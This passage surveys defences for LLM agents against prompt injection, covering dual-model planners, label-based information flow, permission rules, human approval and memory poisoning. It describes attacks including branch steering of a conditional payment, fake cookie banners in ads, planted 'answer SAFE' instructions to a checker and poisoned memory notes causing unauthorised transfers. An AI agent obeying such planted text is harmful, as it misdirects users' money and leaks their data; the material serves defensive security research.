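An agent that operates a screen normally takes a screenshot after every action and uses it to choose the next one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tests whether a planner can do without the screenshots. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request, with branches for the situations it expects. While the program runs, a quarantined model reads the screen. Each part of the plan follows the same routine:

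1. Observe: the quarantined model describes the screen or the elements on a web page.
2. Verify: a quarantined model compares that description with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible". It returns OK, fail or unknown, and the interpreter chooses the branch.
3. Act: the quarantined model finds the coordinates of the button or field named in the plan, and the program clicks or types there.

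In one task, the agent started on drugs.com and had to browse the natural products database. The planner had no information about where the agent would start, so it wrote separate branches for a website, an empty browser page and the desktop. It also added steps for dismissing cookie banners, searching the site and falling back on a general web search. The correct route went through a page of drug categories, which would be hard to guess from the request.

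These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches. They were roughly four times as long as CaMeL's AgentDojo plans and had roughly ten times as many branches. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The researchers put common routines, such as handling cookie banners, into the planner's standing instructions. With this guidance and the verification step, the agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without them.

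The quarantined model therefore determines what is on the screen, whether a condition holds, where to click and whether the task is finished, but it can't add a step to the program. This limit is weaker for screen clicks than for named tools, because the same click command can open a menu, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on where it lands. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies because a policy can't determine what a click will do from its coordinates.

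The researchers also built a FIDES version, in which the planner reads yes-or-no answers and chooses one step at a time. Repeated questions could reveal a lot about the screen, so they limited each run to 70 function calls and each variable to five uses. This version solved 40 of the 60 tasks in up to five attempts, one more than the CaMeL version.

### How much performance remained

The tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in browsers, office programs and other applications. The researchers first ran three agents without protection, giving each one attempt per task and at most 15 steps. They then tested the protected design on the tasks that each unprotected agent had solved:

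| Model reading the screen | Solved unprotected, one attempt | Solved protected, one attempt | Solved protected, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (42%) | 39 (65%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (29%) | 48 (63%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28%) | 62 (57%) |

The paper claims that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, based on Claude's result with five attempts. With one attempt, the share was 28%. Users usually have no automatic way to tell which of five attempts worked, and failed attempts can leave unwanted changes behind. But the selection of tasks favours the unprotected agents, which would probably fail some of them if run again.

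The paper also reports a gain of up to 19% for small models, but this compares three protected attempts with one unprotected attempt. On the full benchmark, UI-TARS scored 24.4% unprotected and 29% with protection and three attempts. With protection and one attempt, it scored about 22%, based on the published counts. The protected system also had help from a stronger planning model.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) later tested a related design called COBRA, with Claude Sonnet 5 doing both the planning and the reading. COBRA completed 140 of 361 tasks, about 76% as many as the 184 completed by an ordinary agent using the same model. Both agents were allowed up to five attempts. This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's because the tasks and available tools differed.

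### Branch steering in a two-branch plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Dana $1,000 if the account balance is above $5,000, and otherwise to email her that the payment will be late. A planner might write:

```
account = read_account("checking")
enough = ask_quarantined(f"Is the balance above $5,000? {account}", bool)
if enough:
    send_money(recipient="Dana", amount=1000)
else:
    send_email(recipient="Dana", body="The payment will be late")
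```

The account record includes recent transactions, and whoever sends the user money can write a description. An attacker could send a small payment with a description that misleads the quarantined model about the balance. With branch steering of this kind, the attacker can choose either of the plan's two paths:

| Real balance | Answer the attacker causes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Yes | The agent tries to pay Dana money that the user doesn't have |
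| $8,000 | No | Dana goes unpaid |
| Any | Yes only if the record shows a payment to a clinic | Dana learns whether the user paid a clinic |

The attacker can't change the payee or the amount, or add a third action. The first result could still benefit Dana or someone working with her, and the second could benefit someone who wants to damage their relationship.

In the third case, information leaks through a branch, as with the email sent only above a certain balance, but here the attacker chooses which fact the branch reveals. Dongol analyses a similar plan and shows that labels miss the leak if they track data flow but not control flow.

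*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a similar conditional transfer and finds that checking an action against the user's intent often fails to stop the attack. The user asked for the transfer, so it looks legitimate to a checker that relies on the false balance.

In this example, the planner could have compared the numeric balance with 5,000 in ordinary code and ignored the descriptions. That would stop the attack if the attacker couldn't alter the balance field. But many conditions, such as whether a message is a complaint, are judgements with no such field to check. When an agent works from screenshots, a model usually has to read even a plain number from the image.

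### A fake cookie banner

Almost every browsing plan includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, which makes that step an easy target. The designers of the screen agent placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. When the program queried the quarantined model for the banner's location, the model returned the coordinates of the fake one, and the click took the agent to an attacker's website. If the site hosting the advertisement checked links, the attacker could route the click through an innocent site that didn't.

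Small changes to the pixels of an advertisement on a drugs.com page also led UI-TARS to choose a link to a particular drug instead of the natural products database. UI-TARS gave a plausible reason for the choice. An advertiser could use such an attack to draw agents to its products.

More serious attacks depend on more conditions. An attacker may need only one false answer to redirect the agent or waste its time. The attacker can make the agent transfer money only if the user's task already includes a transfer, the agent is signed in to the account, and the attacker corrupts at least two answers consistently. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and later sends something, and must corrupt both steps.

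### Second opinions and limits on each branch

The researchers tried two ways of checking the quarantined model's answers. In one, a second model compares the answer with the web page's underlying structure, which may show that a "cookie banner" is inside an advertisement. In the other, a model from a different developer also checks the answer against the screenshot.

In ten runs each, the first check flagged six attacks that used a simple advertisement format, and the second flagged five that used a format in which the advertiser controls the page structure. Of 17 legitimate tasks, the first check wrongly flagged four and the second wrongly flagged three. The altered-pixel attack got past even the strictest version. The second opinion comes from another model that can be fooled, so it adds no firm guarantee.

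COBRA limits what each branch may do instead:

1. The planner writes the program from the request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
2. Ordinary code extracts the branches, and the planner adds the permitted destinations, tools and values for each one. It hasn't yet seen any untrusted content from the task.
3. When a condition depends on the screen, the quarantined model returns a typed value, such as a price, and ordinary code selects the branch.
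4. Separate programs check every outgoing web request and every call to an MCP tool against that branch's limits.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA on STEER-Bench, their benchmark of 101 tasks. Attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain dual-model agent and 94.4% against an ordinary agent, counting only the cases that both could run. None of the 199 attacks in the full set succeeded against COBRA, which retained 97% of the plain dual-model agent's performance on legitimate tasks.

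The benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action breaks the limits COBRA enforces at that point. The zero success rate is therefore weak evidence about attacks that steer the agent within those limits. In the Dana example, limits on the payee and amount would still allow the payment the user can't afford, because both match the request. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with shopping. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has to read the total from the screen, where an advertisement could display a false one.

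COBRA also depends on detailed descriptions of websites. Without them, it can restrict which sites the agent contacts but not what the agent does there. On another benchmark, all 14 attacks that misused the site the agent was already visiting succeeded without a description, and none succeeded with one. Few sites may choose to publish such descriptions. When the researchers generated them automatically, the descriptions covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks. The web and MCP checks also miss actions that take other routes, such as a desktop program writing directly to a file.

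Some values have no independent source to check against. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) includes 78 tasks in which a planted value fits the requested type, such as a link to a malicious copy of a software project. Some project identifiers can be confirmed only in the repository itself, so a rule against untrusted identifiers would make those tasks impossible.

### A reader that keeps its tools

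Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, let the model that reads untrusted content choose its own next step. In their system, ELBA, an agent writes programs in Haskell, and a type checker rejects any program that uses operations the developer hasn't allowed. Those programs can start sub-agents, which work as follows:

1. The main program starts a sub-agent with its own running label.
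2. The sub-agent reads untrusted data, and its label becomes more restrictive. It can still write further programs and call tools.
3. Each tool checks the label and refuses any call that the label doesn't permit.
4. The sub-agent's result returns as a sealed, labelled value, so the main agent's label doesn't change.
5. The main agent can pass the sealed value to another tool, such as one that sends direct messages. That tool checks the recipient and the label on the message.

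Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that turns out to continue on a second page. A reader with no tools can report the link, but the system will open it only if the main plan already includes a step for that. An ELBA sub-agent can open the second page itself. An injection could send the sub-agent to a different page and leak sensitive data in the address, so the policies block web requests once the sub-agent has read such data.

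This freedom helped in a test on AgentDojo's Slack suite. With policies enabled, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With so few tasks, the difference for any one model is uncertain, but ELBA also completed more tasks than CaMeL in every set of runs with attacks. The two systems enforced different policies, which may explain some of the gap.

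The benchmark's stock attacks all failed against both systems, even with policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text. With policies off, between 16% and 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies on, none succeeded in 2,940 runs. (The benchmark had marked 29 runs as successful attacks, but the researchers checked each one by hand and found no security violation.)

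The results with policies off show where the risk lies:

| | Reader with no tools | Sub-agent with labelled tools |
|---|---|---|
| Can take a new step after reading | Only if the main plan includes it | Yes, if the label permits the calls |
| What a successful injection can do | Return a false value or steer a branch | The same, and make any call the label permits |
| What happens if a label is wrong | The reader still can't call a tool | The sub-agent may make a harmful call |

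ELBA's labels would still block much of a to-do list from an untrusted page. A sub-agent could read the list and look things up, but the trust rule would block the payments and emails that the user wanted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that current systems ask the user to endorse such actions, which gives an attacker the chance to deceive the user. According to the paper, nobody yet has a principled account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

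## Tool permissions, exceptions and human approval

An agent's rules will eventually block something its user wants. Someone then has to make an exception, which an attacker can try to exploit. Developers can limit this risk by starting with narrow permissions, so that a mistaken exception does less damage, and by helping the agent find ways to complete the task that don't need an exception.

### Permissions for a single task

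Suppose Alice asks her agent to email the March invoice to her accountant, and gives the accountant's address. The agent may have dozens of tools, but this task needs only two of them. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a system for narrowing an agent's permissions to fit a task. Its rules allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them. A rule can also specify what happens when it blocks a call. For Alice's request, rules of this kind might be:

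| Limit on | Rule for this task | Example of a call it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Allow only reading files and sending email | Deleting a file |
| Argument | Read only files in the invoices folder | Opening a file of passwords |
| Destination | Send only to the address in Alice's request | Emailing the invoice to an attacker |

These rules don't require the system to track where data came from, so developers can add them to an existing agent fairly easily. An instruction planted in the invoice couldn't make the agent delete files or email anyone other than the accountant. It could still change what the agent tells the accountant, because no rule covers the body of the email.

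These rules, like permission tokens, suit the Bob example less well than CaMeL's per-call policies, because the agent has to find the destination itself. A rule could allow any address at Bob's company, but that would include the address of an attacker who has an account there.

### Who writes the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer should set permissions, and that outside content must never widen them on its own. A phone app's developer can list its permissions once because the app does a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with every request, and few users would write a set of rules before sending an email. Progent can therefore have a language model draft the rules from the user's request.

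If the model drafts the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted, an attacker can't influence them. But the draft can still be wrong. The model might allow access to the whole documents folder when the task needs one file, or omit a tool the task requires.

Revising the rules partway through a task is riskier. If a model adds permissions after reading a to-do list, whoever wrote the list can influence what the agent may do. It would be safer to let the model remove permissions freely but require the user's consent to add any.

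*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that systems should formally verify the policies that models generate. A proof could show that a set of rules never permits a payment above $500, but not that Alice wanted that limit. According to the paper, checking policies against people's intentions is an open research problem.

### Five responses to a blocked email

Suppose Alice asks her agent to find Bob's address in a message channel and email him a summary of her budget. The channel is untrusted, and the budget's label permits only Alice and Carol to read it. The email policy requires a trusted recipient address and requires every recipient to be a permitted reader, so the email fails both conditions. The system could respond in five ways:

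| Response | What happens | Does Bob get the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The program blocks the email and tells Alice why | No |
| Replan | The agent finds Bob in Alice's saved contacts and sends him a note without the budget figures | No, but he gets the note |
| Endorse | Alice confirms that the address is Bob's, and the program relabels it as trusted | Not yet, because Bob isn't a permitted reader |
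| Declassify | Alice adds Bob to the summary's permitted readers | Not yet, unless she also endorses the address |
| Ask the user | Alice sees the exact email and approves it | Yes |

Endorsement and declassification both change a label, so they also affect later calls. Once Alice has endorsed the address, the agent can write to it again without asking. If she approves only the email instead, neither label changes, so her approval applies to that email alone.

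Endorsement saves effort when many actions depend on one source. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a call that the trust rule would block. The user could approve the ten calls separately or endorse the email once. But if the user endorses the email without noticing a planted eleventh item, the agent can carry out that item too without asking again.

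The same researchers left declassification out of their own system. Whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, and they argue that asking for approval of a specific call accounts for this better than a blanket change to the data's label.

### Planning around the labels

A FIDES planner doesn't know which policies the program enforces. It may read an untrusted email that it could have left hidden, and then find that the program blocks its next action. Kolluri and colleagues built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES to avoid such mistakes:

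1. The tool descriptions tell the planner which policy applies to each tool, and the planner keeps track of the conversation's label.
2. Before revealing a hidden value, the planner calls a planning tool, explains why it needs the value and lists the calls it intends to make afterwards.
3. If those calls require a trusted conversation, the planner can ask the user to endorse the value. Otherwise, it can read the value without asking and let the conversation become untrusted.

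In one run, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password reset link. The planner noted that it only had to report what it found, so it read the calendar entries and the email and answered without interrupting the user to request endorsement.

A bad plan from the planner can't weaken the enforcement, because ordinary code still checks every call. It leads to failed tasks or unnecessary requests to the user.

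To measure autonomy, the researchers count *v*, the number of times in a run that the agent would need a person's permission. They then calculate two scores:

- Approval load is the sum of *v* over all successfully completed tasks.
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v* ≤ *k*. TCR@0 therefore counts only tasks completed without asking anyone.

Earlier studies usually compared a protected agent's TCR@0 with the score of an ordinary agent that could act without limit. This makes protection look expensive to a company that already requires a person to approve every consequential action. On AgentDojo, the average results over five runs were:

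| Model | Agent | Completed without asking | Completed with unlimited requests | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Ordinary, with approval for every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary, with label checks | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |

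With GPT-5, Prudentia completed more tasks unattended than the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals, and it needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. With the older GPT-4o, it needed about three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks unattended. The higher approval count with GPT-4o contradicts the paper's statement that Prudentia consistently reduces approval load compared with all the alternatives. The researchers focused on reasoning models, which they found handled the extra complexity better.

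No people took part in these tests. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every necessary request in a successful run and stop every harmful call that an injection caused. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDojo therefore depends partly on this assumption.

Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on browsing agents. But the two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, don't require the planner to read untrusted text.

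### Finding a way forward after a refusal

Prudentia relies on the planner to find a permitted route, whereas *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code searches for one. Each tool has a contract that specifies the label for its result, the event to record if the call succeeds, and the conditions that must be met before the call can run.

APPA checks every call twice. Before the call, it joins the result's expected label with the conversation's label and checks the combined label against the policy. If it checked only the conversation's current label, it could allow a tool to read a confidential ledger and email it in a single call, and the label would become confidential only after the email had been sent. APPA checks again when the result arrives, in case it differs from what the tool's contract specified.

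The recorded events let APPA enforce rules about order. A company can require the agent to log a clearance ticket before it sends contract terms, or forbid it from sending the same announcement twice. APPA records an event only when a call reports success. If an email goes out but the confirmation gets lost, APPA has no record of it, so the agent could send the email again.

Contracts take time to write, and many tools will start without one. APPA marks the results of these tools as unknown, rather than giving them a strict or lenient default label, and lets the agent keep working until a policy check depends on the missing label. A registered function, called a cast, then assigns a label within a fixed limit. If no suitable cast exists, the check fails. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this is as safe as labelling everything in advance, provided no cast assigns a label less restrictive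 than the correct one.

When APPA refuses a call, it tells the agent which routes the policy leaves open:

| Why the call can't proceed | Possible routes |
|---|---|
| An earlier step is missing | Run the tool that records it |
| The data isn't trusted enough, or a recipient may not read it | Get an approval for this exact call, or use a registered function that cleans the data or settles an unknown label |
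| The result would make the conversation's label more restrictive | Accept the restriction, or read the result in a separate branch |

Further reading can't fix the second problem, because the conversation's label never becomes less restrictive.

A branch is a temporary copy of the conversation and starts with the same label. As with an ELBA sub-agent, reading untrusted data there doesn't affect the main conversation. Before the branch starts, the main agent can fix a format for the answer, which limits an attacker in the same way as FIDES's typed answers. The developer has to decide whether the main agent may treat the answer as trusted. Discarding a branch doesn't undo its actions, such as sending an email.

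An approval in APPA applies only to the exact call that the program presents. If Alice approves the budget email to Bob, the agent can't use her approval for a different address or message. Approvals can come from fixed rules, a person or another language model, and the developer sets limits on what each may approve.

### What recovery added

The researchers tested APPA on Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office tasks, with three current models. APPA completed 535 of 600 runs, or about 89%, and none of the attacks succeeded. Comparable agents with enforcement turned off completed 90% to 92.5% of runs, but attacks succeeded in 30% to 39.5% of them.

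In another test, using GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of runs. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35% without the ability to carry out suggested recovery plans. No attacks succeeded in any version, so blocking alone was enough to stop them, but the agent needed recovery to complete most runs.

APPA reduced task completion more on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that the researchers didn't design. Agents with APPA completed 64% to 77% of runs, depending on the model and instructions, while unprotected agents completed 83% to 98%. No attack succeeded in the 720 attacked runs. Some runs were marked as failures because their answers, though correct, lacked the exact phrase the scoring program required.

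The comparison with FIDES is weak evidence of which design is better. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and attacks succeeded in 26% to 35%. But the researchers designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms, and the policies they gave FIDES lacked several of the rules being tested, such as those about exact recipients and the order of steps.

### A model that judges releases

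FLOWSEAL, designed by Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to decide whether some private data may leave. Their paper, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, considers an attacker who asks the agent for help in an ordinary conversation, without planting an injection. In one attack, the attacker creates a shared page of true and false statements about another person's health, then asks the agent to tidy it by deleting the false ones. The remaining statements reveal the truth. This attack exposed 75.6% of the protected items when the agent's instructions required strict consent checks.

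FLOWSEAL adds a check outside the agent's conversation:

1. The program registers private records along with their owners and the people who may receive them.
2. It keeps track of which records might have influenced the agent's output.
3. It intercepts everything that the agent tries to write or share. It allows trusted recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
4. For any other recipient, it gives a separate model the relevant records and the proposed output. That model answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.

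The designers prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly answers SAFE. They also tested what happens without its judgement. These results are for an attack that asks the agent to contribute private details to a shared document:

| How the program decides | Protected items leaked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The separate model judges each output | 0.5% | 72.4% |
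| Always block | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Without the model, the program either made the agent useless or let it leak about a quarter of the protected items. The 0% result overstates the problem, because every recipient in the test was unknown and the owners ignored all requests for permission. A company could put colleagues on the trusted list. Even so, FLOWSEAL relies mostly on a model's judgement to separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

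The design therefore restores the dependence it was meant to remove, but confines it to a smaller, better protected component. The agent can't skip the check, and the attacker can't argue with the checker over several messages. The checker doesn't see the conversation, and its task is much narrower than the agent's. Against the deletion attack, the leak rate fell to 2.3%. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate was zero, compared with 34.7% under another defence.

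But Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from these tests, although it is the attack that matters most for agents that read untrusted content. They suggest handling it with stronger models and filters. The checker reads private records, which can include emails from outsiders, and output that an attacker may have influenced. Either could contain an instruction to answer SAFE. An attacker might also split a secret across several messages that each look harmless.

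The checker can also be too strict. In tests where the owner would consent to sharing if asked, FLOWSEAL delivered the information in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested. The designers attribute this to the agent asking for consent less often.

The harm a model's mistaken judgement can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can only block calls that the rules allow, its mistakes may stop some useful work but can't weaken the rules. In FLOWSEAL, the model can release data that the labels alone would block, so a mistake can cause a leak. APPA also allows model approvals, but lets a developer restrict them to particular recipients or levels of trust. A similar limit in FLOWSEAL could stop the model from releasing the most sensitive records to any recipient the owner hadn't named.

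### Risk tiers and approval fatigue

People make mistakes as well, especially if they face too many requests. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose matching the amount of checking to the possible harm:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Reading public or openly shared data | A basic check of the data's source |
| Yellow | Changes within the user's own environment | A quick confirmation if any argument is untrusted |
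| Red | Irreversible actions, or actions visible to outsiders | Full capability checks and multi-factor approval |

The tiers are a sensible idea, but their boundaries need work. Tallam and Miller put moving a file to a shared folder in the yellow tier, although this could reveal the file to everyone with access to the folder. Their red tier includes all email. Read literally, it would require multi-factor approval even for a message that came entirely from the user's request, which CaMeL's own policies could allow without approval. For an agent that sends a lot of email, the tiers could increase the number of approval requests.

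The paper doesn't test the tiers on an agent. It cites a figure that similar schemes preserve over 90% of legitimate work, but that figure is for access control in cloud systems.

All these designs aim to prevent approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. There is little direct evidence of this with agents. Kolluri and colleagues cite older research on security fatigue and on alerts in clinical software, and Kravchenko and colleagues cite a field study of browser warnings, but neither group measured how people respond to an agent's requests. Shim and colleagues used a language model to play the data's owner. It therefore isn't clear how far the number of requests would have to fall before people read each one carefully.

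Fewer approval requests would help only if users could judge the ones that remain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies human error as a factor in two of the eleven real attacks it analyses, and warns that users may allow something harmful because they don't understand the approval prompt. An attacker may also be able to influence the text the prompt displays.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the data's labels and origin, since an attacker can't alter the labels. In the Bob example, a request could show that the recipient's address came from a post in the channel, and which account posted it. Alice would learn much more from this than from a request to allow an email, but she would still need to know whether the address was really Bob's.

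## Storing what was read: memory across sessions

Approvals and narrow permissions protect an agent while it works on a request. But many agents save notes, summaries and user preferences, and load them in later conversations. By then the agent may see only its own note about a web page or email, not the original. An attacker whose text gets into memory could cause harm in a later conversation, even if the agent does nothing harmful on the day it reads that text.

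### How a saved note loses its label

*SPA* gives the example of an invoice that an agent handles over two days. On Monday, the user asks the agent to fetch an invoice from Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the planner reads the stored details, the instruction can change the plan. If the planner only passes the account number to the payment tool, the attacker still gets the money even when the plan is correct.

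On Monday, a rule requiring a trusted account number would have blocked the payment. But if the invoice's label exists only in the running program, it is lost when the session ends. On Tuesday, the memory tool returns a note that the agent wrote, and a system that treats the agent's own notes as trusted labels it trusted. Every later check then allows the payment, because the checks compare labels without re-examining the invoice. Microsoft's Agent Framework would also treat the note as trusted if a developer forgot to label the memory tool.

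Confidentiality labels can disappear in the same way. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on day one and copies the figure into an operations report on day four. The FIDES-style checker has information only from the second session, so it can't connect the report to the forecast. NeuroTaint saves its labels with the stored note, which lets it make the connection.

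Many agents condense long histories into short notes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such a note can keep the part of the history that triggers an action but lose its suspicious wording and any sign of its source.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested this with a scripted agent. In the first session, the agent summarised an outside supplier's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email because of it:

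| Memory design | Label on the summary | Was the email sent? |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Trusted | Yes |
| Digital signatures only | Trusted | Yes |
| MemLineage, which records each note's sources | External | No |
| No access to stored notes | Trusted | No, because the agent recalled nothing |

The signature failed because it proved only who had saved the summary. With live models and no protection, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the email in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10, while GPT-5.2 never sent it. None of them sent it with MemLineage, but with so few runs the true rate could still be well above zero.

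### Studies of poisoned memory

Ouyang and Hou describe several earlier attacks, which differ mainly in how the attacker gets text into memory. AgentPoison plants entries that the agent retrieves when a request contains a chosen trigger. MINJA needs only ordinary conversations with the agent. MemoryGraft plants false records of past experience, which the agent may then imitate. In Zombie Agents, web content enters memory through the agent's normal updates and later causes an unauthorised action.

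*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites reported injection success rates of up to about 99.8%. That is the highest figure, not a typical one, and an agent may not act on a planted entry. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving more material helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities, and that existing prompt-injection defences only partly cover memory poisoning.

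*Utility Under Attack* (2026) examines false statements rather than planted instructions. The target system screens everything before saving it. The screen catches 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless text containing suspicious words. Those are good figures for a filter, but they measure how well it detects instructions, not false statements.

The same system also ranks memories by a relevance score plus a bonus for trusted sources. *Utility Under Attack* found no usable setting for this bonus. An untrusted memory could not appear if it competed with a moderately relevant trusted one. The paper suggests reserving a limited number of places for untrusted memories instead, but doesn't implement this.

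If a system can control which actions untrusted memories can cause, it doesn't need to hide them from the agent. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes a firewall that separates whether a memory is useful from whether it can justify an action. An agent could then use a supplier's email to answer a question about an order, but not to justify a payment.

### Planning from descriptions of stored data

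SPA, released in August 2026, keeps labels across a series of requests and doesn't let the planner read stored content. It handles each request as follows:

1. The planner receives the request, the tool descriptions and a list of stored items. The list describes each item and its format, and identifies the request that produced it, but leaves out its contents.
2. The planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
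3. A checker works out the label of every value in the plan. If any tool call would break a policy, it rejects the whole plan.
4. An interpreter runs the plan. When the plan retrieves a stored item, the item's original label comes with it.
5. The program stores each new result in three parts: the value, its label and a description for later planners.

The planner writes the description before the tool returns anything, so an attacker who controls the result can't insert text into the description. But the description only reflects what the planner expected, so an item described as "details of the Acme invoice" could contain anything that fits the declared format.

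Plans can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving an item, calling a tool, asking the quarantined model, displaying a result, branching and looping. The checker can therefore see how every value depends on the others. Labels also carry into branches and loops, as in CaMeL's strict mode. If a plan fails, the request ends without the planner receiving the error or trying again. This closes the route that CaMeL's retries leave open, but it also lets small mistakes end a task.

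The quarantined model's answer inherits the labels of everything it read, so a summary of untrusted text remains untrusted, and so does a summary of that summary. SPA applies this rule to short answers too, so even a yes or no based on an untrusted email can't trigger a call that requires trusted data.

A separate policy covers what the user sees. If a result breaks this policy, SPA replaces it with a redaction marker and shows the rest of the answer. The designers chose this milder response because displaying text has no outside effect. That holds only if displaying the text doesn't load images from an attacker's server.

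In the invoice example, Tuesday's planner can find the stored details from their description and write a plan to pay the invoice. The checker then finds that the account number is untrusted and rejects the plan before any money moves. It would also reject a plan to pay a genuine invoice, because SPA gives the user no way to endorse the account number.

### Splitting AgentDojo tasks into several requests

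AgentDojo starts every task with a fresh agent, so it can't test memory. The SPA evaluation therefore splits AgentDojo's 97 user tasks into episodes of two to five requests, in which later requests depend on earlier results. In one episode, the user asks the agent to find a networking event, then asks for the invitees' email addresses. The injection is in place from the start, and the benchmark scores the episode after the last request.

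GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, did both the planning and the reading. Each configuration faced 949 attacks:

| Configuration | Benign utility, single request | Attack success rate, single request | Benign utility, several requests | Attack success rate, several requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning first, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planning first, with label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
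| No label checks, stored contents visible to planner | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.6% |

The 0.2% is two runs, and in both SPA had already rejected the plan. They look like scoring errors, so label checks probably stopped every attack. These included four single-request attacks that succeeded when the checks were off. In those four, the quarantined model had read planted text, and its answers led to three unauthorised transfers and a password change.

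But these results provide little evidence about attacks that are stored in memory and take effect later. Even when the planner could read everything in storage, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The designers attribute this low rate to the benchmark's stock injections, which weren't written to affect a later request, and call for attacks that are written to do so.

Label checks prevented the agent from completing almost half of the tasks it could complete without them. About 53% of single-request runs and 45% of multi-request runs ended with a rejected plan, typically because the plan would have sent an untrusted tool result to a tool that required trusted data.

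Hiding the stored contents reduced utility much less. When an earlier request had saved the necessary item, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. Across all cases, including those where nothing had been saved, the rates were 80.1% and 73.4%. A planner can usually find what it needs from a description, so most of the lost utility comes from the rules about using the data.

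SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools, which would help against hostile tool servers. The planner then works with imagined tools, which the program later tries to match to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and benign utility without label checks was 14.1% on single requests. That figure is inflated, because five banking tasks counted as complete when nothing had run.

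### Summaries that mix sources

Suppose Alice's agent saves one summary of her budget note and a supplier's email. SPA's rule makes the whole summary untrusted, including the spending limit Alice wrote. MemLineage tries to be more selective by estimating how much each source contributed to the summary.

It gives every entry a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external) and every link between a source *p* and a new entry *c* a weight *w* between 0 and 1. The new entry then gets the level

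level(*c*) = max of level(*p*) over all sources with *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ

where τ is a cut-off that the developer chooses. The new entry inherits the least trusted level among the sources that matter. If every weight is 1 and τ is below 1, the rule gives the same cautious result as an ordinary join.

The risk comes from estimated weights. If no source exceeds the cut-off, τ, MemLineage treats the entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewrite. With τ at 0.3, the fifth rewrite has a weight of about 0.22, so it loses the untrusted label. With a higher cut-off, the label is lost sooner. An attacker could also surround a planted passage with trusted material to reduce its weight, or benefit from an agent that saves a summary without recording its sources.

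A stricter setting denies sensitive actions based on entries that have no recorded source or any link to an untrusted one. It blocked all three of these attacks in scripted tests, but it also refused an email the user had directly asked the agent to remember.

MemLineage can recover some tasks by checking each argument separately. If a payment's account number comes from an untrusted note but a trusted bill contains the right one, the program replaces the number and lets the payment proceed. In a scripted test of 13 legitimate actions involving mixed sources, checking each argument allowed nine, while labelling the whole context allowed none. Neither method let an attacker's value through.

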